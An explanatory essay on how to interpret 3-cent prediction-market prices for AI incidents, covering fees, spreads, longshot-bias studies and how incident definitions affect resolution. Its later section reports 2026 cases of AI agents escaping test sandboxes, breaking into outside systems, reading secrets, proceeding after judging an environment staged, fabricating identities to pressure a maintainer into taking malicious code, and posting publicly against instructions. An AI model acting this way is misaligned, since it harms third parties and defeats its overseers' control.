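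Small orders can cost more because Kalshi keeps most customers' balances in whole cents, according to its *Fee Rounding*. A person who buys one contract at 3 cents therefore pays 4. Some markets also charge makers, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. The news site InGame reports that their rate is a quarter of the taker rate. Until a July change to the formula, makers paid a flat 0.25 cents per contract, a quarter of the price of a 1-cent contract and a twelfth of the price of a 3-cent one.

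A flat fee adds proportionally more to the price of longshots, contracts priced below 10 cents. The broker Robinhood charges 2 cents per contract, InGame reported in September 2026. When yes is priced at 3 cents, a Robinhood customer therefore pays 5 cents for yes or 99 cents for no. The customer can expect to profit only if the probability is above 5 percent or below 1 percent.

Polymarket is cheaper. It uses the same kind of formula, with a rate of 0.04 for technology contracts and 0.05 for general ones, and charges makers nothing. A taker who buys 100 technology contracts at 3 cents pays about 12 cents in fees. These terms apply until 20 November 2026. Polymarket's *Trading Fee Schedule* for its separate US exchange set the taker fee at 0.10 percent of the purchase price in April 2026, or less than a cent for the same order.

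The smallest allowed price change also matters. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), a study of Kalshi, reports that all trades took place at whole cents between 1 and 99. Under that rule, a contract worth 2.6 cents and one worth 3.4 cents may both trade at 3, and a contract on an impossible event can't trade below 1. Kalshi has since allowed fractions of a cent (its fee documentation includes an example at 5.5 cents), so the smallest step now depends on the contract.

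The bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers accept, is often larger than the fee. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on US inflation six days before the figure came out. Buyers were offering 28 cents for yes, but buying yes immediately cost 32. The price shown was 28 cents, from the last trade. Only $33.60 worth of contracts was available at 32 cents, although much more was available at 33.

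A 4-cent spread matters little for a contract near 30 cents. Around 3 cents, it would mean that yes costs 5 cents and the highest bid for it is 1 cent, so no costs 99. Even without fees, a trader who accepts the existing offers has no profitable trade if they believe the probability is between 1 and 5 percent. The displayed price may be the midpoint between the bid and the asking price for yes, or it may be the last trade, which could be several days old on a quiet contract.

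### Why people buy longshots

Costs explain why nobody corrects a price that is too high, but not why anyone pays it. One explanation is that some buyers like long odds. A person who pays 3 cents for a 1 percent chance of a dollar loses 2 cents on average, but may enjoy the small chance of multiplying the stake by 33, as with a lottery ticket.

Another reason is the tendency to give rare events too much weight. Page and Clemen describe research in which people begin by treating all the listed outcomes as equally likely and then adjust too little. On a yes-or-no question, they would start at 50 percent. The price looks the same whether buyers misjudge the odds or know them and like the gamble, although better information might stop the first group and wouldn't stop the second.

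Longshots can also be overpriced even when nobody likes gambling and beliefs are right on average. Suppose people with $100 between them trade a contract, and each bets everything on the side that seems more profitable. Those holding $97 of it think the probability is 1 percent, and those holding the other $3 think it is 10 percent. At a price of 3 cents, the $3 buys 100 yes contracts and the $97 buys 100 no contracts, so every bet is matched. The average belief, weighted by money, is only 1.27 percent.

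A market price can differ from traders' average belief, as Manski showed in 2006. In his model, a price of 3 cents means that 3 percent of the money belongs to people who think the probability is higher than 3 percent, since each dollar bet on yes must be matched by about 32 dollars on no. Bürgi and colleagues report Manski's limits for the average belief as P² and 2P − P² for a price P, or 0.09 percent and 5.91 percent for a price of 3 cents. The average is near the lower limit only if nearly everyone thinks the event is impossible, and near the upper limit only if a few people are certain it will happen.

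Real traders don't usually bet everything they have. If they limit their bets according to a particular attitude to risk, called logarithmic utility, and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price equals the average belief, as other economists replied to Manski. But Bürgi and colleagues note that this fails for every other attitude to risk in economists' standard family. Beliefs about a rare event are also unlikely to be symmetric around 3 percent, because nobody's estimate can be more than 3 points lower, while many people's could be far higher.

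The cost of waiting makes disagreement matter more. If the contract in the example has a year to run and pays no interest, people who put the probability at 1 percent won't bet against it at 3 cents. By the formula above, they will bet against it only once the price rises to about 4.8 cents. People who put the probability at 10 percent would pay that price.

Evidence from recent markets suggests waiting isn't the whole explanation. Bürgi and colleagues found that cheap contracts on Kalshi were overpriced even within ten days of closing, when waiting costs about a tenth of a cent at 4 percent a year. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket and found losses on contracts below 10 cents by two of its three ways of counting. The losses also appeared in markets without reported fees and among experienced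 traders.

A separate test covered events where traders can use the same collateral to bet against several outcomes, such as rival candidates, of which only one can win. Betting against longshots takes less cash there, so buyers of longshots should lose less if the cost of capital is what keeps prices too high. They did not lose less, which counts against that explanation for Polymarket as a whole. The result is weaker evidence about a contract on a single AI incident, which has no rival outcomes to share collateral with and may have a year or more to run.

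Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested whether a fixed group of gamblers causes the losses. The 10 percent of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6 percent of the following month's purchases below 10 cents, but they earned about the same returns on those purchases as other buyers. A taste for long odds may still help explain the losses, but it would have to be fairly common rather than confined to a few people who choose especially badly.

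### How much a correction is worth

Polymarket has a contract on whether an AI will be charged with a crime before 2027. In June 2026 an aggregator of market prices listed it at 8 percent, with about $6,500 of open interest (the money tied up in unsettled contracts) and $205 of trading a day.

Suppose a trader knows that the true probability is 3 percent. If "no" contracts cost 92 cents, $1,000 buys about 1,087 of them, which will pay $1,054 on average, for an expected profit of $54. The same $1,000 would have earned about $20 in interest over half a year at 4 percent, and the fee at the technology rate is about $3. That leaves roughly $31 to compensate the trader for researching how prosecutors treat software and taking a 3 percent chance of losing the whole $1,000.

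The trader probably couldn't make even that much. An order of $1,000 is nearly five days' trading on this contract, and would push the price of no above 92 cents before it was filled. A smaller order would move the price less but also earn less, so a professional seems to have little reason to make the trade.

The same lack of money makes the price easy to influence. Someone with a few hundred dollars who enjoys the bet, or who wants a higher number for journalists to quote, could keep it at 8 percent for some time. But low volume does not necessarily push prices in one direction. On Intrade, Page and Clemen found no significant effect of trading volume on calibration after dropping the least active markets. Thin markets may just be noisy, with some prices too high and others too low, but that does not help a reader who has only one price.

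### When the event affects the payout

Most of the errors so far make the price too high, but for a severe event the price can also be too low, because the buyer may not be able to collect. Suppose an AI failure would damage the financial system so badly that the exchange has only a 50 percent chance of paying. If the failure has a 6 percent probability, a yes contract on it is worth 3 cents. Polymarket's collateral protects winners against a loser who can't pay, but it doesn't help if the digital token it is held in loses its value or nobody is left to resolve the contract.

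Money may also buy less after a catastrophe. In the extreme case of human extinction, no buyer could spend the winnings, so a yes contract is worth nothing to someone who cares only about the payout, even if the probability is 50 percent. A low price on such a contract therefore doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

For less extreme events, let v be the value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Leaving aside fees and waiting, yes is worth buying up to a price of

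p × v / (p × v + 1 − p).

The denominator reflects that the cash the buyer gives up would also be worth less after the event. If a dollar would be worth half as much, a 3-cent price matches a probability of 5.8 percent, and if it would be worth a tenth as much, the same price matches 23.6 percent.

Hedging has the opposite effect. Money may be worth more to a company after an AI break-in that causes it losses, so the company may pay extra for a contract that works as insurance. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to the company after the break-in (v = 2), it would pay 3 cents for a contract with a 1.5 percent chance of paying a dollar. Most incidents that cost a billion dollars would hurt particular firms but leave banks, exchanges and most traders largely unaffected. In those cases, hedging seems likely to matter more than the risk that the contract won't be paid.

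In practice, current contracts are probably too small for serious hedging. To cover its potential $50 million loss with 3-cent contracts, the company in the earlier example would pay $1.5 million and other traders would have to put up $48.5 million, which is thousands of times the open interest on Polymarket's AI-crime contract.

### The range that one price allows

Combining these costs gives the probabilities at which an informed taker would not trade when the price is 3 cents. The calculation assumes that 3 cents is the midpoint between a bid of 2 cents and an ask of 4. A taker pays 4 cents for yes or 98 cents for no, plus the fee. The calculation also assumes that the taker can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, unless the table gives another figure.

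| Assumptions | Probabilities that leave no profitable trade |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, one month left, 3.5 percent interest on positions | 1.8 to 4.3 percent |
| Polymarket technology contract, one year left, no interest | 0 to 4.3 percent |
| Same Polymarket contract, trader requires 10 percent a year | 0 to 4.6 percent |
| Same Polymarket contract, half the chance of being paid if the event happens | 0 to 8.6 percent |

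On the one-year Polymarket contract, the no side would cost about 98.1 cents with the fee. That money would grow to 102 cents in a savings account, while the contract can never pay more than 100. Even traders certain that no would win would earn more from the savings account, so informed traders can't be relied on to bring the price down to 1 cent or to zero. They have a reason to buy the yes side if the probability is above 4.3 percent, and at 20 percent they could expect to get back nearly five times their money. The price is therefore better evidence against a probability of 20 percent than against zero, provided that winners get paid and enough people are watching the contract to notice if the price is too low.

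## How cheap contracts have resolved

Costs, tastes and disagreement can make a 3-cent price wrong. To measure how wrong such prices have been, researchers compare the prices of past contracts with their outcomes. If people who paid x cents earned an average return of r, then x × (1 + r) percent of their contracts paid out. For example, if buyers at 3 cents lost half their money on average, the events happened 1.5 percent of the time.

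By this measure, 3-cent contracts on Kalshi have resolved yes about 1.3 percent of the time. On Polymarket, the rate has been between 2.4 and 3.1 percent, depending on the averaging method.

### Heavy losses on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues studied Kalshi contracts from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. They kept those that were open for at least 24 hours, had at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a bid-ask spread of no more than 20 cents. That left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract they took the last price before closing and, where available, the price at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Counting the yes and no sides separately gave 313,972 prices, a third of them at 10 cents or less.

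People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, after fees. At 3 cents, the fee adds about 0.2 cents to the cost. If buyers at that price also lost 60 percent, those contracts paid out about 1.3 percent of the time. Even buyers who posted their own offers lost money on cheap contracts, though less than those who accepted someone else's price.

That group mixes 1-cent contracts with 10-cent ones. The study also fits a straight line to the profit on yes contracts, which gives a separate estimate for 3 cents. With price P and profit both in cents, the line for all contracts is

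profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × P.

Contracts priced at 3 cents lose 1.63 cents on average, so the event happens about 1.4 percent of the time. The same calculation gives these estimates for other groups of contracts.

| Kalshi contracts | Yes prices in the data | Estimated frequency at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 156,986 | 1.4 percent |
| Entertainment | 25,541 | 0.3 percent |
| Politics | 26,819 | 1.2 percent |
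| Crypto | 8,150 | 1.2 percent |
| Financial markets | 27,123 | 1.7 percent |
| Climate and weather | 29,924 | 2.1 percent |
| Economics | 24,405 | 2.1 percent |
| Other subjects | 15,192 | 0.8 percent |
| Events with only one contract | 16,433 | 2.5 percent |

These figures are rough, because a line fitted to prices from 1 to 99 cents need not be accurate at 3 cents, and at 1 cent the line for all contracts gives a negative probability. The estimate for economics is also very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But all the estimates are below 3 percent, which fits the heavy losses on cheap contracts.

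Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening, because the slope of the line was smaller in 2025 than in 2024. But there is no sign of improvement at 3 cents, where the estimate was 1.4 percent in 2024 and 1.2 percent in 2025.

### Three averages on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had far more data, with 561 million purchases in 591,187 Polymarket contracts that had resolved by March 2026. About 101 million of those purchases were below 10 cents. They calculated what each one would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the contract resolved, and averaged the returns in three ways.

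| What gets equal weight | Average return below 10 cents | 95 percent interval | Frequency at 3 cents, if the same return applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3 percent | −8.4 to −4.2 | 2.8 percent |
| Each dollar spent | −19.4 percent | −47.0 to +8.3 | 2.4 percent |
| Each event | +4.1 percent | +1.3 to +6.9 | 3.1 percent |

An event here is a heading that can contain many contracts. A presidential election is one event, with a separate contract for each candidate.

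To see how the sign can change, suppose one event has nine cheap contracts that return −20 percent on average, and another has a single cheap contract that returns +40 percent. The average over the ten contracts is −14 percent, while the average over the two events is +10 percent. If 95 percent of the money went into the nine-contract event, the average over dollars is −17 percent. Polymarket's figures differ for the same reasons. Events with many contracts tended to have worse returns, which lowers the average over contracts. Events that attracted a lot of longshot money also tended to have worse returns, which lowers the average over dollars.

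The average over dollars shows how longshot buyers did as a group. Its interval is wide enough to include both a large loss and a modest gain. The averages over contracts or events are more relevant for interpreting a single price.

When each contract counts equally, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, yet buyers lost 6.3 percent. This is possible because the same error in points is a larger share of a lower price. For example, one group of contracts might cost 1 cent each and pay out 0.5 percent of the time, while an equally large group costs 8 cents each and pays out 9 percent of the time. The first group is overpriced by half a point and the second is underpriced by one point, so on average the contracts pay out a quarter of a point more often than their prices imply. But buyers lose 50 percent on the first group and gain only 12.5 percent on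 the second, for an average return of about −19 percent.

Contracts priced below 5 cents are closer to the price in question, and their results vary just as much with the method of averaging. The average return was −0.5 percent over contracts (with an interval that includes zero), −17.9 percent over dollars and +8.0 percent over events. The results also depend on the period chosen. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out contracts scheduled to close less than 90 days before the data ended, the average over contracts for all prices below 10 cents rose from −6.3 to +30.7 percent, while the average over dollars fell to −24.4 percent.

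Part of the gap between the exchanges may come from how the studies measure returns. The Kalshi study deducts fees and uses prices from the last ten days, and buyers who accepted a seller's price made more than half of its cheap purchases. On Polymarket, such buyers lost 31 percent per contract on longshots, while buyers who posted their own offers lost 3.5 percent. So a 3-cent price is more likely to be too high if the buyer accepted the seller's offer than if the seller accepted the buyer's.

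### Subject and time to expiry

On Polymarket, too, longshot returns vary by subject. Counting each contract equally, buyers lost 16 percent in politics, 21 percent in technology, 25 percent in weather and 26 percent in culture. In sports they gained 2 percent, which is not clearly different from zero. Some results change greatly when each dollar counts equally instead. The 25 percent loss in weather becomes a 25 percent gain, and a 3 percent loss in finance becomes a 72 percent loss.

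Informed buyers may account for some of the variation. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examines bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. These bets won 14 percent of the time overall but 25 percent in politics, where officials may know about a decision before the public does. Most of that price range is well above 10 cents, so the result doesn't conflict with the losses on cheap political contracts. But it suggests that a large bet on an unlikely outcome sometimes deserves more attention than the average record implies.

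Le measures how the real probability behind a price varies with subject and time to expiry. For each combination, the study estimates a slope b and an intercept that convert prices into probabilities. If the intercept is zero, the real odds equal the price's implied odds raised to the power b. In that case, the price is accurate when b is 1, cheap contracts are overpriced when b is larger, and they are underpriced when b is smaller.

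The lowest price in Le's estimates is 5 cents, or odds of 1 to 19. Kalshi's political contracts with more than a month to run have a slope of 1.73, which changes those odds to about 1 to 163, or a probability of 0.6 percent. For entertainment contracts at the same horizon, the slope is 0.96, so 5 cents corresponds to 5.6 percent. In the last hour of weather contracts, the slope is 0.69, and 5 cents corresponds to nearly 12 percent. These conversions leave out the intercepts, which can shift the answers. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is statistical noise, so the real differences are probably smaller.

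Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out, when a 5-cent price implies a chance of about 2 percent. This fits the argument that the cost of waiting pushes up the price of longshots, although traders also know less that far ahead.

*Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined contracts on maximum temperatures in ten cities over the following days. Cheap temperature ranges were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the day's peak, but slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before it. In July 2026, betting against every range priced at 10 cents or less, 30 to 48 hours ahead, would have won 97.8 percent of 11,924 bets and still lost 0.1 percent before fees.

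In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that prices on Kalshi's contracts for basketball, baseball and ice hockey games were close to the true frequencies during most of a game but not in the last ten minutes. In ice hockey, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in those minutes almost never won. The final minutes of a game have little in common with a year-long contract on an AI incident, but studies that pool trades regardless of how long the contract has left to run include many of these late trades.

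### Why losing candidates say little

Many of the cheap contracts in these studies are on mutually exclusive outcomes. A temperature event usually has 7 to 11 ranges, and exactly one of them wins. If there are ten ranges and their prices add up to 1 dollar, the average price is 10 cents and one contract in ten pays out, so prices are right on average however little the traders know. Traders can still favour the wrong range, but if the cheap ranges are too expensive as a group, the others must be too cheap.

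Separate AI incidents have no such constraint, since all or none of them could happen in a given year. If traders misjudge how common such incidents are, every yes price can be wrong in the same direction.

Events with many outcomes also fill the lowest price bins with contracts that are almost certain to lose. An election with 40 candidates may supply 35 contracts that nobody takes seriously, and all of them will resolve no. Prices in a bin with thousands of these contracts can look accurate, or slightly too high, even if traders can't estimate the chance of something that has rarely happened.

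Contracts that are the only one in their event are a better comparison. They make up only about a tenth of the yes prices in the Kalshi data. At 3 cents, they resolve yes an estimated 2.5 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the study gives no clear evidence that a 3-cent price is too high for them. On Polymarket, longshot buyers lost 2.3 percent per contract in events with a single contract and 34 percent in events with more than 25.

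Even so, most of these contracts are probably unlike a contract on an AI incident. One example of a single contract that Bürgi and colleagues give is whether the temperature in a given place will pass a certain level on a given date. About two-thirds of Polymarket's events are about cryptocurrencies, and these average 1.2 contracts each, so they must make up most of the single-contract events there. Someone who trades such contracts sees a result every day or even every hour, and can correct a mistaken estimate quickly.

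### From cheap contracts to AI incidents

People who trust a low price on an AI incident often reason that cheap contracts resolve yes about as often as their prices imply, and that contracts on AI incidents are cheap, so their prices are about right.

The claim about cheap contracts is accurate to within a couple of percentage points, but the error can be large relative to the price. Contracts priced at 3 cents on Kalshi have resolved yes closer to 1 percent of the time. A decision can depend on that difference, as the example of the $1 million safeguard showed. The argument's weaker point is its assumption that AI incidents resemble the contracts in the data.

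A pattern learned from elections and sports may not hold for AI, because Le's model predicts poorly for a subject left out of the data used to fit it. Le's comparison of the two exchanges also excludes the 42.5 percent of Polymarket contracts that fit none of its categories. That group includes technology launches and would probably include AI incidents.

Some traders may also be insiders at AI companies. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on these exchanges, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk (2026) on the usefulness of prediction markets, written by the head of an AI forecasting company. People who know about an incident that is not yet public could push the price up, so a low price would be some evidence that no such incident has happened. Insiders have no such advantage in predicting incidents that haven't happened yet.

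The Kalshi prices behind the 60 percent loss also all come from a contract's last ten days, while an AI incident contract may have a year to run. Le's longest time category covers everything beyond a month, so it groups contracts with five weeks left with those that have a full year left.

Low trading volume is a weaker objection than it may seem. On Kalshi, only the least-traded fifth of contracts stood out as more biased, and on Polymarket, longshot buyers lost the most per dollar in the most heavily traded contracts. Asterisk found that higher volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting 90 days or more, but not in shorter ones. That could matter for AI incident contracts, which would usually be long. Still, at the $205 a day seen in June, Polymarket's contract on an AI being charged with a crime would trade about $75,000 in a year, not far below the $82,000 median that Asterisk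 gives for markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures.

Repetition seems more important. Traders in daily temperature contracts can compare hundreds of past prices with outcomes. They have no such record for a new kind of incident, and AI systems change from one year to the next, so even a good record could go out of date. During the pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases, including one on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. Asterisk reports that it traded at 3 percent a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes. A single yes is weak evidence that 3 percent was wrong. But the traders' experience with many weeks of similar contracts was of little use once a new variant changed the rate of infection.

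The rules for resolving an AI incident contract are also harder to apply than those for a contract on a temperature reading. Calibration studies compare prices with the exchange's rulings, so they can show that traders predicted the rulings well, but not necessarily the events.

It would be better to look directly at how AI incident contracts have resolved than to rely on this comparison, but none of these studies reports how many such contracts it includes. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe classify 3,656 of their resolved contracts, or 0.6 percent, as technology. Only some of these can be about AI incidents, though a few more may have other labels. Asterisk counts "some dozens" of markets tracking AI on the two exchanges, with $25 million of trading on which company will have the best model. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on real markets, uses 29 series of Kalshi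 contracts, and its AI category also consists of model rankings and industry events. The number of resolved contracts on rare AI incidents is therefore unknown but probably small, and may be far below the roughly 300 independent questions needed to distinguish a 3 percent probability from a 1 percent one.

A defender of the argument can reply that every subject differs in some way and that the general record is still the best starting point. On Kalshi, cheap contracts were overpriced in nearly every group that Bürgi and colleagues examined, regardless of year or trading volume. The likely causes, such as a taste for long odds and the cost of waiting, don't depend on the subject. Technology contracts on Polymarket, the nearest available category, also fit the pattern. Their average loss was 21 percent, so a 3-cent price would imply a probability of about 2.4 percent. Someone who claims that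 AI incidents are underpriced should explain why buyers would treat them differently from almost every other longshot, which they overpay for.

This is a good reason for a reader who knows nothing else to start at 3 percent or a little below, but it doesn't rule out 10 percent, because these datasets could contain a group of badly underpriced AI contracts without anyone noticing. Suppose that 50 of the 3,647 technology contracts with purchases below 10 cents were about AI incidents, that all 50 traded at 3 cents, and that the true probability was 10 percent. Their buyers would have more than tripled their money on average. But those gains would raise the average return on all 3,647 contracts by only about 3 percentage points, which would be hard to notice because the 95 percent interval for that average runs from −36 to −6 percent.

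## What counts as an AI incident, and when a question resolves yes

An incident contract pays out when somebody rules that an incident happened, so its price depends on how the contract defines an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025, and adopted a working one that covers both events that caused harm and events that could have but did not. Two organisations that keep public lists of AI incidents treat the second group differently.

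### Harm, near harm and hazard

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurs. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, as well as breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't, is therefore a hazard and not an incident.

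The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm" in which an AI system played an important part. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The database records an incident if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

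The word "alleged" also matters because the database records what public sources claim without establishing whether the claims are true. A contract that relied on its entries would therefore be partly a bet on what people allege.

The OECD's own list depends on news coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. They then label each article about the event, and the event gets the most common label. If two out of three articles about a break-in describe only a danger, the monitor records a hazard.

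### Misuse, malfunction and autonomous failure

Both definitions include harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. Atherton and McGregor call this misuse and distinguish it from failure, in which a system does something harmful that goes against its task or reasonable expectations. Failure is close to what the OECD calls malfunction, which its paper does not define.

People who worry about AI agents acting on their own need a different category, autonomous AI failure. It covers harm or unauthorized acts caused by an AI system's own actions, not by a person directing it to that end. This excludes misuse but includes unauthorized acts that hurt nobody. If a doctor relies on an AI's wrong answer, the answer is a malfunction but hardly an autonomous failure, because the doctor decided to act on it.

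The best-known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), so the attack was an autonomous AI failure. It is also an incident under both definitions, because the OECD counts harm from systems still in development, and the database usually excludes test failures, but only those that stay inside the test.

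It is less clear whether the incident involved a deployed system. The agents were being tested, so they were not deployed in the ordinary sense. But *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the behaviour appeared "in deployment, not just in testing", because the agents reached real systems. A question about deployed AI could resolve either way unless its rules cover this case. The same agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, which was unauthorized access but not a break-in at another organisation.

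When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, it found three further cases, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. According to IST, Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one run, the model reasoned that its plan would be an attack on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Nobody had directed Claude at these organisations, so the breaches fit the definition of an autonomous failure, though a strict judge could still blame the people who set up the test.

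The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw a near miss in its own tests when an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. In another case, an OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment to post on a public website, despite instructions to post results only on the company's internal chat.

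Two more cases help mark the boundaries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which people had directed Claude against their targets. The other case is hypothetical: a coding agent in ordinary use deletes a customer's data after being told not to touch it. The table shows our own reading of how the definitions apply to all six cases, not rulings by the OECD or the database.

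| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | Autonomous AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Incident | Yes |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | Incident | Incident | Yes, but human error contributed |
| Maintainer refuses an agent's malicious code | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Yes |
| OpenAI model posts publicly against instructions | Hazard at most | Probably not an incident | Yes |
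| People use Claude for espionage | Incident | Incident | No |
| Coding agent deletes a customer's data | Incident | Incident | Yes |

Only the espionage campaign and the coding agent clearly involve deployed systems. Just one of the six cases, the hypothetical coding agent, would count toward a question about autonomous failures of deployed systems that cause harm.

### What two real questions ask

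In July 2025, Manifold's market *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89 percent. It resolves yes if it becomes public that a leading AI model has caused or attempted significant harm without being trained to cause harm. "Attempts" is interpreted liberally, so a chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates would count. But the question is about AI "spontaneously developing harmful goals", and the rules exclude a model that a student has trained to escape from toy test environments, even if it then escapes from a real one.

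The Hugging Face attack shows how much this leaves to the judgment of the person resolving the question. The agents did significant harm and the public knows about it, which supports resolving the question yes. But they had been given a hacking task, and IST interprets their actions as an attempt to complete it, with no broader goal. Someone could reasonably decide that they resembled the student's model and resolve the question no.

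In May 2026, Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* stood at 25 percent. To resolve yes, an incident must cause more than $100 million in quantifiable damage during 2026, the damage must be directly attributable to the AI system's uncontrolled behaviour, and the incident must be publicly documented by 31 December. The question excludes misuse and systems "operating as designed (even if harmful)". IST classes the Hugging Face, Anthropic and UK cases as level 2 on its 0-to-5 loss-of-control scale, but none of them would count here without documented losses above $100 million. Even with such losses, someone could argue that Claude was operating as designed, since it was following an instruction to find a way through a security exercise.

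The two prices can't be compared directly because the first question had about three and a half years to run and the second had seven and a half months. If the risk was constant, 89 percent over the longer period comes to about 47 percent a year, or 33 percent over the shorter one, which is not far above the second question's price of 25 percent. Anyone who believed both prices would have to think that nearly three in four rogue AI incidents cost over $100 million, even though bad advice from a chatbot can count as one. Different people set the two prices ten months apart, with play money, and they apparently gave the damage threshold far too little weight.

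This example shows how much a question's wording should affect its probability. Suppose a forecaster expects two publicly known unauthorized acts a year by leading AI models. She thinks one in four involves a deployed system and one in a hundred costs over $100 million. A colleague agrees with those fractions but expects four acts a year. If the events are independent and arrive at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

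| What must happen within a year | Forecaster expecting two acts | Colleague expecting four |
|---|---|---|
| Any such act | 86 percent | 98 percent |
| An act by a deployed system | 39 percent | 63 percent |
| An act costing over $100 million | 2.0 percent | 3.9 percent |

Changing the resolution rules moves the first forecaster's answer from 86 to 2 percent, though her beliefs stay the same. Doubling the expected number of acts at most doubles the answer. The shares are beliefs too, and the one in a hundred could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But two people who quote 86 and 2 percent may agree about everything, so the first thing to check is whether they are answering the same question.

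### From an event to a yes

Even with clear rules, an event has to become public in time, and somebody has to judge that it qualifies. The chance that a question resolves yes is

chance of the event × chance that it becomes public before the deadline × chance that it is judged to qualify + chance of a false yes.

The second factor is conditional on the event happening, and the third is conditional on it also becoming public in time. A false yes is a yes resolution without a qualifying event, for example because early reports were wrong.

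Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI agent breaks into an outside company this year. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the public finds out before the deadline, and then a 60 percent chance of a ruling that the event qualifies. Ignoring the chance that the question resolves yes by mistake, the probability of a yes is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 percent. A trader who thinks the break-in has a 10 percent chance should then treat 3 cents as a fair price, ignoring the costs of trading and waiting.

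It also works in reverse. The table shows what chance of the event is consistent with a 3 percent chance of a yes.

| Public in time | Judged to qualify | Chance of a false yes | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0 | 3.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 0 | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 1 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 2 percent | 3.3 percent |
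| 20 percent | 50 percent | 0 | 30 percent |

A company deciding whether to protect itself needs the last column. Secrecy and strict rulings make the price too low for that purpose, while questions that wrongly resolve yes make it too high. Severe incidents are harder to hide, so a billion-dollar failure is probably more likely to become public than a quiet break-in.

### When the 2026 incidents became known

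The 2026 cases give some idea of how long disclosure takes. All of them involved models under test.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Developer's model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 16 July | 21 July |
| Claude's three breaches | Earliest in April | 30 July | 30 July |
| Agents in UK government tests | Before August | 4 August | 4 August |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but the company didn't know which model the system used. It speculated that the model could have been a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone can download. The disclosure referred to an "attacker" who used the agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* also described the agents as the attacker's and noted that the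 company had not publicly attributed the attack. On that evidence, the attack looked like misuse.

OpenAI also didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face for help cancelling stolen credentials, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI (2026) published its account the next day. By the count in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, that was ten days after the attack began.

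If the attack had begun on 24 December and the same delays had followed, the public would have heard of it on 29 December and learned that it was OpenAI's on 3 January. A year-end contract on a break-in by an AI agent might have resolved yes, but there would not have been enough evidence to resolve yes on a contract that required the AI to act without a person's direction.

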